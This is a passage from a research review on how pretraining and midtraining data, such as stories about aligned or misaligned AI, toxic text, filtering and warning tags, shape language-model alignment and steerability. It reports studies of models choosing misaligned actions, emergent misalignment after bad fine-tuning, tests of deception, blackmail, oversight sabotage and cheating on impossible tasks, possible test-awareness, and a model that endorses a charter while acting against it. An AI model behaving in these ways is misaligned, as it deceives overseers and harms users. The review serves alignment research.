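Timing alone does not easily explain this pattern, since midtraining lies between the other two. The concentration of the stories may matter more. They made up about 1% of the text in midtraining but half of it at the very end, which may be why the final batch worked well. Low concentration might also explain why Minder and colleagues' late comments had so little effect on choices in AI dilemmas, since they too were spread thinly through the data.

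A developer who wants to add aligned stories can probably do so at the end of training, using little compute. How to handle existing stories of bad AI is less clear, because they are scattered throughout the corpus. Filtering them out helped little when aligned stories were present. For post-trained models with aligned stories throughout, the rate was 15.6% on filtered text and 13.2% on unfiltered text. With the instruction to be harmless, the rates were 7.3% and 9.3%.

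Training on the aligned stories modestly lowered average scores on seven general benchmarks, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The largest drops were on tests of physical common sense and easy science questions, and the model with aligned stories throughout had the lowest average.

### What the two-choice questions measure

The misaligned answers are meant to be easy to recognise. GPT-5.2 chose them less than 1% of the time when Tice and colleagues told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they asked it to pick what a misaligned AI would do. This confirms that the questions are clear, but also shows how easily a capable model can give whichever answer the prompt asks for. A low score is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do while carrying out a long task with access to real tools. The researchers did not test their 6.9-billion-parameter models on such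 tasks because the models couldn't handle them.

The stories also closely resembled the test questions. Each article question had an average of about 2,800 aligned stories written about similar situations. The textbook questions had none, but they covered much the same subjects as the article questions, in the same format. Fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well. The researchers suggest that novels spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that small models can't generalise from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions. Either way, the large effect depends on stories that resemble the questions.

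Two further experiments tested whether the effects last. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models mostly kept their post-training misalignment rates, so benign fine-tuning did not remove the benefit of aligned stories or bring back the base models' bad behaviour.

In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. All of them developed emergent misalignment, and none of the four kinds of pretraining was consistently better at preventing it. The model with aligned stories had behaved well on the two-choice questions, but after training on the financial advice it recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

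Labelling the stories may offer some protection. In the quarantine-token experiment by O'Brien, Young and colleagues, one model was trained on documents about AI systems that deceive, cheat and preserve themselves. Although these documents were not about advice, the model still gave less risky advice than a model trained without them. Tice and colleagues used bad stories differently. In this experiment, the stories and the later bad examples carried the same label.

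### Larger models and longer post-training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same stories on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned stories, another on 340 million tokens of misalignment stories, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, but no safety training.

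On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. That order did not hold on tests that were less like the stories. On chat tests covering deception, blackmail, sabotage of oversight and other behaviours, both models trained with stories did at least as well as the one trained without them. The model with aligned stories did better on blackmail, but the one with misalignment stories did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, including impossible programming tasks that tested whether they would cheat, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

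The researchers suggest that both kinds of story make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour more efficiently in reinforcement learning. This is close to the explanation that stories familiarise a model with the dilemmas, and it would also fit Tice and colleagues' surprising result. But the third model had no extra training, and without a model trained on 340 million tokens about another subject, we can't tell whether the content of the stories helped. The models trained on stories might also have become better at noticing that they were being tested, which the researchers did not measure.

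These results make the original worry look less serious for models with extensive reasoning training. They don't settle whether early stories matter, because the researchers added theirs only after pretraining.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, had more success with documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave. They trained models on these documents, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values depending on which specification their documents discussed, and the method substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agent tests. Training on documents that explain the reasons for good behaviour may generalise better than training on stories about particular choices, although the two studies also used different models and post-training.

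Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied how easily later training can override the effect of such documents. They invented a world in which an AI system assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained their largest model, with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AI systems that follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the two later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

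The researchers then changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew, contrary to the charter, and repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

In the reverse experiment, a model that had read about profit-seeking AI systems chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 164 examples that favoured the charter reduced this to 46%. If stories about misbehaving AI work in a similar way, a small number of well-chosen examples in post-training could undo much of their influence. But the setting is artificial, most results come from a single run, and the examples addressed exactly the choice in the test. Developers can't write examples for every situation in which a model might misbehave.

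### How much pretraining matters

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be, not like the Terminator. It considers training in values and reinforcement learning on difficult tasks much more important.

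The example of Claude is good evidence against the crudest version of the hypothesis, in which models simply copy film villains. It is weaker evidence about rare or subtle misbehaviour, which would be hard to notice in ordinary use. But Tice and colleagues' comparisons give the argument some support. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which had more extensive post-training and no added aligned stories, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. Their model with aligned stories at the very end had the same rate, and the one with aligned stories throughout did only 2 points better. Olmo 3 also had far more pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, but it does show that a developer can get a similar score on these questions without adding the stories.

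## Measurements inside the models

The experiments so far judge a model mainly by what it writes. To find out why exposure, labels or timing would change that, researchers have also examined models' activations, usually with linear probes. Exposure to toxic text might lead a model to represent toxicity along a clearer direction in its activations. Filtering might make it easy for a model to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text, and tags might teach it to associate a marker directly with a kind of content. The order of training might also have a separate effect on the activations. The measurements support parts of each explanation, but they are better evidence of what a model can distinguish than of how easy it is to control.

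### A cleaner direction for toxicity

Li and colleagues base their explanation on superposition, the name for the overlap that arises when a network has more features than dimensions. They measure the overlap with a quantity they call entanglement:

entanglement of feature i = largest |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

Each v is a unit vector along a feature's direction, so v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between two features' directions. A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it points in the same or the opposite direction as another. Opposite directions count as fully entangled because moving along one always means moving backwards along the other.

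Suppose three features share a plane. If they spread out evenly, each lies on a line 60 degrees from the other two and has an entanglement of cos 60°, or 0.5. If two of the lines are instead 20 degrees apart, the third can sit 80 degrees from both. Its entanglement falls to 0.17, while theirs rises to 0.94. Reducing one feature's entanglement can therefore increase that of others.

When two directions overlap, steering along one also moves the activations along the other. A push of 10 units along the first moves them 1.7 units along the second if the cosine between the two is 0.17, and 9.4 units if it is 0.94.

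Some overlap is unavoidable. For N features in M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound limits how low the largest entanglement can go:

largest entanglement ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

With 12 features in 4 dimensions, the bound is √(8 / 44), or about 0.43, but the lowest value that 12 features can reach is 0.5. Reaching the bound would require every pair of lines to be the same angle apart, and in four dimensions this is possible for at most six lines.

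Li and colleagues used these numbers in a toy experiment. They trained a tiny transformer, with an internal state of only four dimensions, on sequences from three Markov chains (random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before). The chains supplied 12 features in total. One chain contributed less data than the other two, and the size of the gap varied between datasets. The researchers trained ten models on each dataset. When this chain was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

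The toy experiment supports the idea that rare features overlap more with others. But it only shows this difference shrinking, which doesn't explain why 4chan posts stopped helping once they made up more than 10% of the training data.

### Probes in the 4chan models

Li and colleagues measured probe accuracy in OLMo-1B instead of entanglement, because measuring entanglement requires a list of all the model's features, which nobody can produce for a real language model. They assumed that a linear classifier can detect a concept more easily when the model represents it better. They compared a model trained without 4chan posts with one trained on 25% 4chan data, fitting a probe to each of the 384 attention heads.

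The 4chan model's average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.18. The interval presumably reflects variation between heads, so it doesn't show how much the average would vary between training runs. Li and colleagues put more weight on the upper end of the distribution, where the 4chan model had more heads with high accuracy. That is reasonable, because their steering method uses only the 30 best heads, and the gain among those could be larger than the average gain. Comparing the best 30 heads in each model would test this more directly.

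The comparison also leaves out the model where steering worked best, the one with 10% 4chan data, since the researchers describe no probes for it. They tested how well the models could label ToxiGen statements as toxic when asked. The models kept improving at this as the 4chan share rose, even after toxicity under steering had started to increase. Being better at labelling toxicity evidently isn't enough to make a model easier to steer.

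In another test, Li and colleagues fitted probes to online comments and looked up the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model, but chance could easily produce that gap in lists this short. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's list includes "Gay". Both directions seem to mix hostility with the names of groups it often targets. Pushing a model away from such a direction could suppress harmless mentions of those groups, which is the kind of damage Xu and colleagues found with earlier methods.

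### How much exposure a direction needs

There is better evidence that frequency in the pretraining data shapes a model's internal structure for facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's activation for the answer (trumpet) from its activation for the subject (Miles Davis).

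They then used the formula to edit the activations, for example to make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of successful edits correlated with how often the subjects and answers had appeared together in the training text (correlation 0.82). Edits worked at least 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

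This is closer to a test of controllability than probe accuracy is, because it measures whether an intervention changes the answer. In the OLMo models, the thresholds held from an early checkpoint at 41 billion tokens to a late one at 2 trillion, so the number of appearances seemed to matter and not when they occurred. If toxicity worked the same way, training on a fixed amount of toxic text early rather than late would make little difference.

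Toxicity may well work differently. Merullo and colleagues left out non-factual associations and observed natural frequencies without changing them, so common facts may also be easier to edit for reasons other than frequency. The counts are also hard to apply to toxicity. Li and colleagues' clean corpus had 20 billion tokens of C4. It would have contained more than a quarter of a million toxic documents, given C4's average of a little over 400 tokens per document and Welbl and colleagues' estimate that 0.6% of documents are toxic. If a few thousand examples were enough, the clean model should already have had a good direction for toxicity. But insults are far more varied than capital cities, and any one form of abuse could still have been rare.

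In one exception in the study, OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time when given a few worked examples, although the average star and constellation had appeared together only about 21 times in its training data. Internal edits worked only 44% of the time. A model can evidently learn an ability from little data without representing it in a way that is simple to edit. If a filter misses a small amount of harmful text, a model might likewise learn a harmful ability that is hard to edit.

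In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that toxicity becomes detectable early in training. They fitted probes to 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at separating toxic from benign ToxiGen statements rose during early pretraining and then fluctuated around the same level. The researchers also computed steering directions from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and applied them to the finished chat model. Moderate steering roughly halved the share of toxic output and hardly changed perplexity.

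A direction found halfway through pretraining therefore still worked after the rest of pretraining and chat training. This weakens one argument for showing a model toxic text late, which is that its internal directions keep shifting and what it learned early becomes useless. The result doesn't show that early toxic text is better, because Qian and colleagues studied a single model with ordinary pretraining data.

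Their results also show that steering a model on one trait can change another. Steering the chat model towards truthfulness reduced its toxic output from 9.2% to 3.6%, but steering it away from stereotypes lowered a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 37% to 29%. Overlapping directions could cause both effects, although steering might also have disturbed the model more generally.

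### Familiar and unfamiliar text

The model with the least medical training text learned to refuse medical questions best, which a cleaner direction can't explain. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only had to separate tokens it had trained on from tokens it hadn't.

They tested this with two sets of probes. The first set classified about two million labelled tokens as medical or non-medical. Filtered models did only slightly worse than unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The second set had to tell papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. Filtered models could recognise medicine as a whole but had trouble making distinctions within it.

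This fits the idea that filtering can make it easier for a model to refuse a whole subject but harder for it to recognise toxicity. Insults consist mostly of familiar words, so a model needs examples of those words combined in hurtful ways to recognise them, and filtering removes those examples.

The refusal results for the other filtering methods fit this explanation reasonably well. The model trained with loss masking still read medical tokens as context, so they were not entirely unfamiliar, and this may be why it refused no better than the unfiltered model. Document filtering kept many pages that contained a few medical words, so that model had seen the vocabulary but knew little about the subject. This is a guess, but that combination may be worse than either knowing the subject or never having seen the vocabulary, which would explain why the model learned refusals worst.

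The neurology result doesn't prove the explanation, because a model that knows no medicine would struggle with medical specialities whatever it used to recognise medicine. Better tests are possible:

- Remove both medicine and law from the pretraining data, then train the model to refuse only medical questions. If it relies on unfamiliarity, it should also refuse legal questions. If it attempts the legal questions, however badly, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.
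- After refusal training, train the model further on ordinary medical articles. Its refusals of medical questions should fade as the words become familiar, and fade faster than after the same amount of text on another subject.
- Remove slurs token by token from a corpus but leave the polite forms of contempt. The resulting model should find it easy to recognise text full of slurs and hard to recognise the polite version. Equal success at both would count against the explanation.

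The legal test seems the most useful because it would also show whether filtering several subjects at once makes it impossible to control them separately. Rathi and Radford expect filtering to prevent such fine-grained control.

### A learned link between a tag and its content

Warning tags may work more simply. A model trained to predict tags that appear only in harmful passages has to learn which passages are harmful.

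Sam and colleagues fitted probes to web pages that GPT-4o-mini had labelled safe or unsafe. They measured separability with the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random unsafe page higher than a random safe one. In the final layer, separability was highest for the models trained on tagged data from the start. Without tags, starting the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues early improved separability only slightly. The first and 13th layers showed similar trends, with less separation overall.

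Sam and colleagues interpret this as a much cleaner internal distinction between safe and harmful content. But the way a language model predicts tokens almost guarantees a result like this in the final layer. The probability of the tag depends on

score of tag = u · h

where h is the model's final activation and u is a fixed set of weights for the tag. The tag is likely only when this score is high compared with the scores of other tokens. Training on tags therefore pushes the activations for harmful text along u, and a linear probe only has to find that direction. The probe may be detecting the model's prediction of the tag and nothing more.

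Researchers could test this by removing each activation's component along u and then fitting new probes. If harmful and safe text were still easy to separate, the tags would have taught the model something broader than how to detect tags. If the advantage disappeared, the early start would only have made the model better at detecting tags, which would still be useful for SafeBeam.

As with the safety results, the improvement can't be credited to timing alone, because an earlier start also meant more tagged text.

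### Traces of when a model learned something

If timing matters in itself, a model's activations for a piece of text should depend on when the model was trained on it. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found such a difference in a fine-tuned model. They gave 16,000 famous people meaningless names, split them into six groups, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about one group at a time.

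Afterwards, the researchers averaged the model's activations for new questions about each group. Along one direction, the six averages lay in the order in which the model had been trained on the groups. A probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names the researchers had not used to fit it. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence did not explain the result.

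The trace persisted through 30 more passes of training on all six groups mixed together, even though this training did not reward keeping the groups distinct. Accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

The direction reflects the amount of training as well as its timing. Training on an old group again moved it to the recent end, and training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 moved it further toward that end. The experiments on safety data have the same trouble separating timing from amount. The direction between never-seen and previously seen names also put the groups in the right order. That indirectly supports Rathi and Radford's explanation, since it shows that familiarity can leave a linear trace that a model could learn to use.

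We do not know whether models normally use the trace. After extra fine-tuning, the model could report with about 80% accuracy which of two stages a name came from, so the information is accessible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test whether the trace affects ordinary answers, and they did not test refusals or steering. They worked only with fine-tuning. The direction probably existed before that fine-tuning, because it was similar across separate runs with different names, but nobody has shown that it records the order of pretraining data.

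A developer could look for a trace of harmful training text in the activations of models like those of Sam and colleagues. If harmful text from the last 40% of training left a stronger trace than the same amount from the first 40%, the effect of timing would be measurable in the activations. The developer could then shift the activations along the trace and count refusals to test whether the trace affects safety.

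### What preference training leaves in place

Much of the argument for exposure depends on the claim that post-training hides toxicity instead of removing it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an influential early source for this claim, examined GPT-2 medium before and after DPO.

The researchers first fitted a probe that separated toxic from non-toxic online comments with 94% accuracy. They then searched the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons made swearwords or insults more likely. To test whether the probe's direction affected the output, the researchers subtracted it from the final layer. This reduced average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.245 on prompts designed to provoke abuse, and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.6.

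DPO reduced toxicity a little further, to 0.208, but it barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. The toxic neurons became less active because many small changes elsewhere kept the model's activations away from the patterns that triggered them. Lee, Bai and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic mechanism, and showed that the toxic behaviour was easy to restore.

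This finding helped to inspire Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts, but later work revised the explanation of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. Doing this for the 256 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe reproduced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts spread over all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the activations away from the toxic direction, and the others moved them towards it.

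The weights again hardly changed, so the claim that the mechanism survives still holds, but toxicity is not confined to a few neurons. Yang and colleagues also reproduced much of DPO's effect by adjusting neurons according to how their outputs lined up with the toxicity direction. A clearer direction might therefore still help DPO. That would fit the large benefit Li and colleagues found when they applied DPO to their 4chan model, but nobody has looked inside that model to see how DPO changed it.

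### Reverting to pretraining behaviour

A mechanism that survives post-training can also return. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and compare a model to two springs joined end to end. Under the same force, a stiff spring stretches less than a soft one. In their theory, the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

size of dataset × change in fit to that dataset ≈ the same for every dataset

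Further training should therefore disturb a model's fit to a small dataset much more than its fit to a large one. Olmo 3 was trained on about 130 times as many tokens in pretraining as in post-training. If the rule held exactly, a little further training would disturb what the model learned in post-training about 130 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

The rule is only approximate and depends on assumptions about how the data are distributed, which Ji and colleagues list as the theory's main limitation. The theorem also includes the datasets' sizes but not their order, because it treats the model as if it had been fitted to all of them together. It therefore can't account for Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text protected refusals much better when it came last.

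The experiments measured losses and behaviour, not activations. In one, the researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on text written by the others. Training on text from an earlier checkpoint gave a lower loss than training on text from a later one in all 27 comparisons, although some margins were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is fairly weak evidence that fine-tuned models tend to return towards their pretrained state, because the earlier checkpoints may have written more predictable text.

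A second experiment is more convincing. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop in safety was also faster in larger models, and in TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion. This agrees with Lu and colleagues, who found that the protection provided by a fixed amount of safety text nearly vanished after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining.

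Elasticity counts against Li and colleagues' argument. If further training pulls a model back towards its pretraining data, one trained on a lot of 4chan would be pulled towards worse behaviour. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data to make alignment last, though they consider it expensive. Maini and colleagues' results fit this view, since fine-tuning on mathematics brought their models most of the way back to the harmfulness of their base versions.

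Both arguments could be right, since toxic exposure might make a model easier to correct initially but also make the correction easier to undo later. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune their corrected models further, so their experiment doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

### Why separability doesn't guarantee control

Several of these studies measured both how well a probe could separate two kinds of text and how well a method changed the model's behaviour. When the probe separated the texts better, the method did not always work better.

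| Study | Separability | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Slightly higher with 25% 4chan than with none | Steering worked best with 10% 4chan |
| Qian and colleagues | Rose early in pretraining, then levelled off | Checkpoints with better probes gave better steering directions |
| Rathi and Radford | Nearly equal in large filtered and unfiltered models | Success at learning refusals differed widely |
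| Sam and colleagues | Highest with tags from the start | An early start was best for SafeBeam on plain requests, but usually not for ordinary sampling |
| Yang and colleagues | Above 91% accuracy in all four models | Steering cut toxicity by 31% to 47% |

Qian and colleagues provide the best evidence that probes can predict control, but their checkpoints also differed in general ability, which could have improved both the probe results and control. Rathi and Radford provide the clearest counterexample. Their probes identified medical tokens in every large model, yet the document-filtered model failed to learn when to refuse.

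Broader studies of steering do find a connection. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested 36 datasets, each contrasting a behaviour with its opposite. It measured how far apart the two groups of activations were, compared with the spread within each group:

d′ = distance between the averages / typical spread within a group

Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer. This makes sense because if two groups form tight, distant clusters, the same push can move most examples from one to the other, but if the groups overlap, that push will be too strong for some examples and too weak for others.

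*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also found that simple measures of separation predicted steerability across several families of models. In its experiments with artificial features, separation was only weakly related to the overall structure of superposition, but strongly related to whether the researchers had found the feature's true direction. Higher probe accuracy in the 4chan model might therefore mean that Li and colleagues had a more accurate steering direction, even if toxicity was no less entangled with other concepts. The paper reports correlations, which don't establish that better separation causes better steering.

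A probe's direction can also be a poor one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why with a standard formula for a linear classifier:

probe direction = (spread within groups)⁻¹ × difference between group averages

The first factor gives more weight to measurements with little random variation. Suppose toxic and benign texts differ by 1 unit on each of two internal measurements, with a variance of 1 on the first and 0.01 on the second. The probe gives them weights of 1 and 100, so its output depends almost entirely on the second. A push along the probe's direction would leave the first measurement almost unchanged, even though the texts differ equally on both.

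*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chooses between conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the two choices steered the model poorly, causing refusals and repetition. An average of several probes worked better. In another setting, the automatic score seemed acceptable even though 98.3% of the outputs were repetitive loops, so it is worth checking that steered text is still readable.

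The success of steering seems to depend most on whether a direction affects the words the model is about to write. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured this for 24 groups of concepts. The measure correlated with the strength of steering at 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Some concepts were present in the activations but had little connection to the output, and steering them did nothing.

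This may explain the mismatch in Sam and colleagues' results. Training on tags builds a direction that is closely connected to one output, the tag itself. That direction may have little influence on whether the next word is abusive or part of a dangerous instruction. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the tag's probability, so a model could become very good at detecting harmful text without becoming less likely to write it.

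## What developers of deployed models have done

Companies that build widely used models also decide how to handle harmful pretraining data, at a far larger scale than these experiments, but they publish much less about the results. In 2023, Google labelled some of its pretraining text for toxicity, while Meta left toxic text in without labels. More recent documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe filtering instead, and most give few details.

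### Google's labels and Meta's unfiltered text

According to the PaLM 2 technical report, Google added control tokens marking toxicity to a fraction of the commercial model's pretraining data. It then measured how the tokens affected the model's text continuations and its behaviour in dialogue. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, group this method with Korbak and colleagues' conditional training.

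Labelling only a fraction of the text is useful in practice because the model also learns to work without labels, as Gao and colleagues found with web addresses. But comparing one model's output with and without a token measures only how strongly the token steers that model. Google would have needed a second model, trained on filtered text, to learn whether labels made PaLM 2 easier to control than filtering would have.

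Meta, by contrast, did not filter toxic text out of the pretraining data for Llama 2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters whose weights anyone could download. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons in *Llama 2*. They wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and to avoid accidentally removing text about some demographic groups. They also stated that unfiltered data allowed the chat version to "generalize more effectively during safety tuning with fewer examples".

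The last reason matters most for controllability but has the weakest support. Touvron et al. cite three papers for it (Welbl et al., Korbak et al. and Xu et al.), but none compares how many safety examples filtered and unfiltered models need. Korbak et al.'s results favour labelled text, which Meta didn't use.

Touvron and colleagues also report observing that models pretrained on less aggressively filtered data "required fewer examples to achieve reasonable safety-alignment". They give no figures and don't identify the models. They trained six versions of Llama 2 on about 900,000 examples of helpful answers, plus anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data made the answers safer without making them less helpful on average. But all six versions started from Llama 2's unfiltered pretraining. Repeating the series with a model pretrained on filtered data would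 have tested the claim about filtering directly.

The unfiltered data was also not very toxic. A classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.5 or more to only about 0.2% of the English documents sampled. It scored each line and averaged the results, so a long page with a few abusive lines could still get a low score. If the toxic documents were of average length, they would make up about 4 billion of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens. That is roughly twice as much text as the 4chan posts in the training data of Li and colleagues' best model, but about one-fiftieth of the share of the corpus. Llama 2 may have had too little toxic text to benefit if a clear internal direction for toxicity depends on that share, as Li and colleagues' toy experiment suggests, but enough if it depends on the number of examples, as Merullo and colleagues found for facts.

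The Llama 2 base models were about as toxic as their competitors. On ToxiGen, 21% to 26% of their outputs were toxic, compared with 22% to 23% for both the earlier Llama models and MPT, another open family. Touvron and colleagues speculate that the lack of aggressive filtering may explain why Llama 2 did no better. Such comparisons can establish little, because scores can vary widely within a family. In the Falcon family, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 15% and the 40-billion-parameter model 23%.

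Pretraining on toxic text wasn't enough to make Llama 2 refuse only harmful requests. The chat version sometimes refused harmless requests that contained words like "bomb", and it did so more often when trained on more safety data. The 210 prompts written to test for such mistakes included a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. A model pretrained on filtered text might have made more of these mistakes, but nobody trained one for comparison.

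Touvron and colleagues warned that Llama 2 needed significant safety tuning before deployment. Meta did this tuning for the chat version, but it also released the base models and relied on whoever downloaded them to do it for those.

### OpenAI's filters

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists hateful content, violence, child sexual abuse material and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons among the material the company's classifiers filter out of the data. OpenAI says most of its effective safety measures come after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. For instance, a page on growing bacteria is useful to both a student and an attacker, but a filter can only keep it for both or remove it for both.

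OpenAI reused its CBRN filters for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight reasoning models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the filters mainly targeted hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets.

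Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, whose biology data had been halved, with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not. They first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the scores were similar, so they concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect. They also suggested that an attacker might gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology text.

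This is weak evidence about filtering in general. The two models were separate products, and other differences between them could have hidden a loss of biology knowledge. Halving the data is a mild change, because half as many biology papers will still contain most of the important facts many times over, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter flagged. The comparison was also about the halved datasets, so it provides little information about the effect of the CBRN filters.

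### Anthropic's paired models

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic pretrained models in pairs, one on ordinary data and one on data without the documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful CBRN content. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples.

To choose a classifier, they needed documents with known labels. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful documents by answering questions from WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, and harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. They graded each classifier with the F1 score:

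F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, when the researchers gave it written rules about what counts as harmful. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94.

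They also combined the small model and Sonnet into a two-step filter. Surprisingly, this filter didn't reduce harmful knowledge, and the resulting model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one on the test of that knowledge. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because real web documents differ from the synthetic ones Claude wrote. A classifier's accuracy on synthetic documents is therefore weak evidence of how filtering with it will affect a model.

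With the small classifier alone, the filtered model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the researchers describe the drop as a third of the model's performance above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Both accuracies have a margin of 0.4 points. If these margins are independent standard errors, the 95% interval for the relative reduction runs from about 22% to 44%. The effect looks real, but it may appear slightly larger than it is because the researchers chose the filter's threshold after comparing several on these tests. They found no significant loss on general knowledge, natural science, code or prose. Results for mathematics were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

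The absolute change is small because the unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance on the subject. The filtered model kept two-thirds of that margin, while O'Brien and colleagues' more aggressive filters brought their models down to chance on a version of the biology questions. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized, and a much larger one might learn more from the hazardous documents that a filter misses, or infer more from ordinary science.

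Chen and colleagues preferred filtering to conditional training because a model trained on labelled text still acquires the harmful knowledge, which a jailbreak might draw out. This is a reasonable argument for weapons knowledge, but they didn't test it by training a model on labelled text. They also left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so their results cover what the model knows, not how well it can be taught to refuse. They suggest extending filters to papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. Tice and colleagues' results make this look less promising, since filtering out text about AI lowered misalignment in their base model but helped much less after post-training.

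### What developers disclosed in 2026

The training-data sections of recent system cards are much vaguer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification", but doesn't specify what the classifiers look for. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so whatever filtering it used did not prevent the model from learning about the subject. The card doesn't show whether Anthropic used a CBRN filter at all, whether such a filter let too much through, or whether the model learned enough from ordinary science.

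OpenAI credits part of GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour to its pretraining data. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment improvements that range from "the composition of our pre-training data" to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't explain what OpenAI changed in the data. OpenAI may have removed harmful text, or it may have added documents about well-behaved AI systems, as its researchers did in their midtraining experiment.

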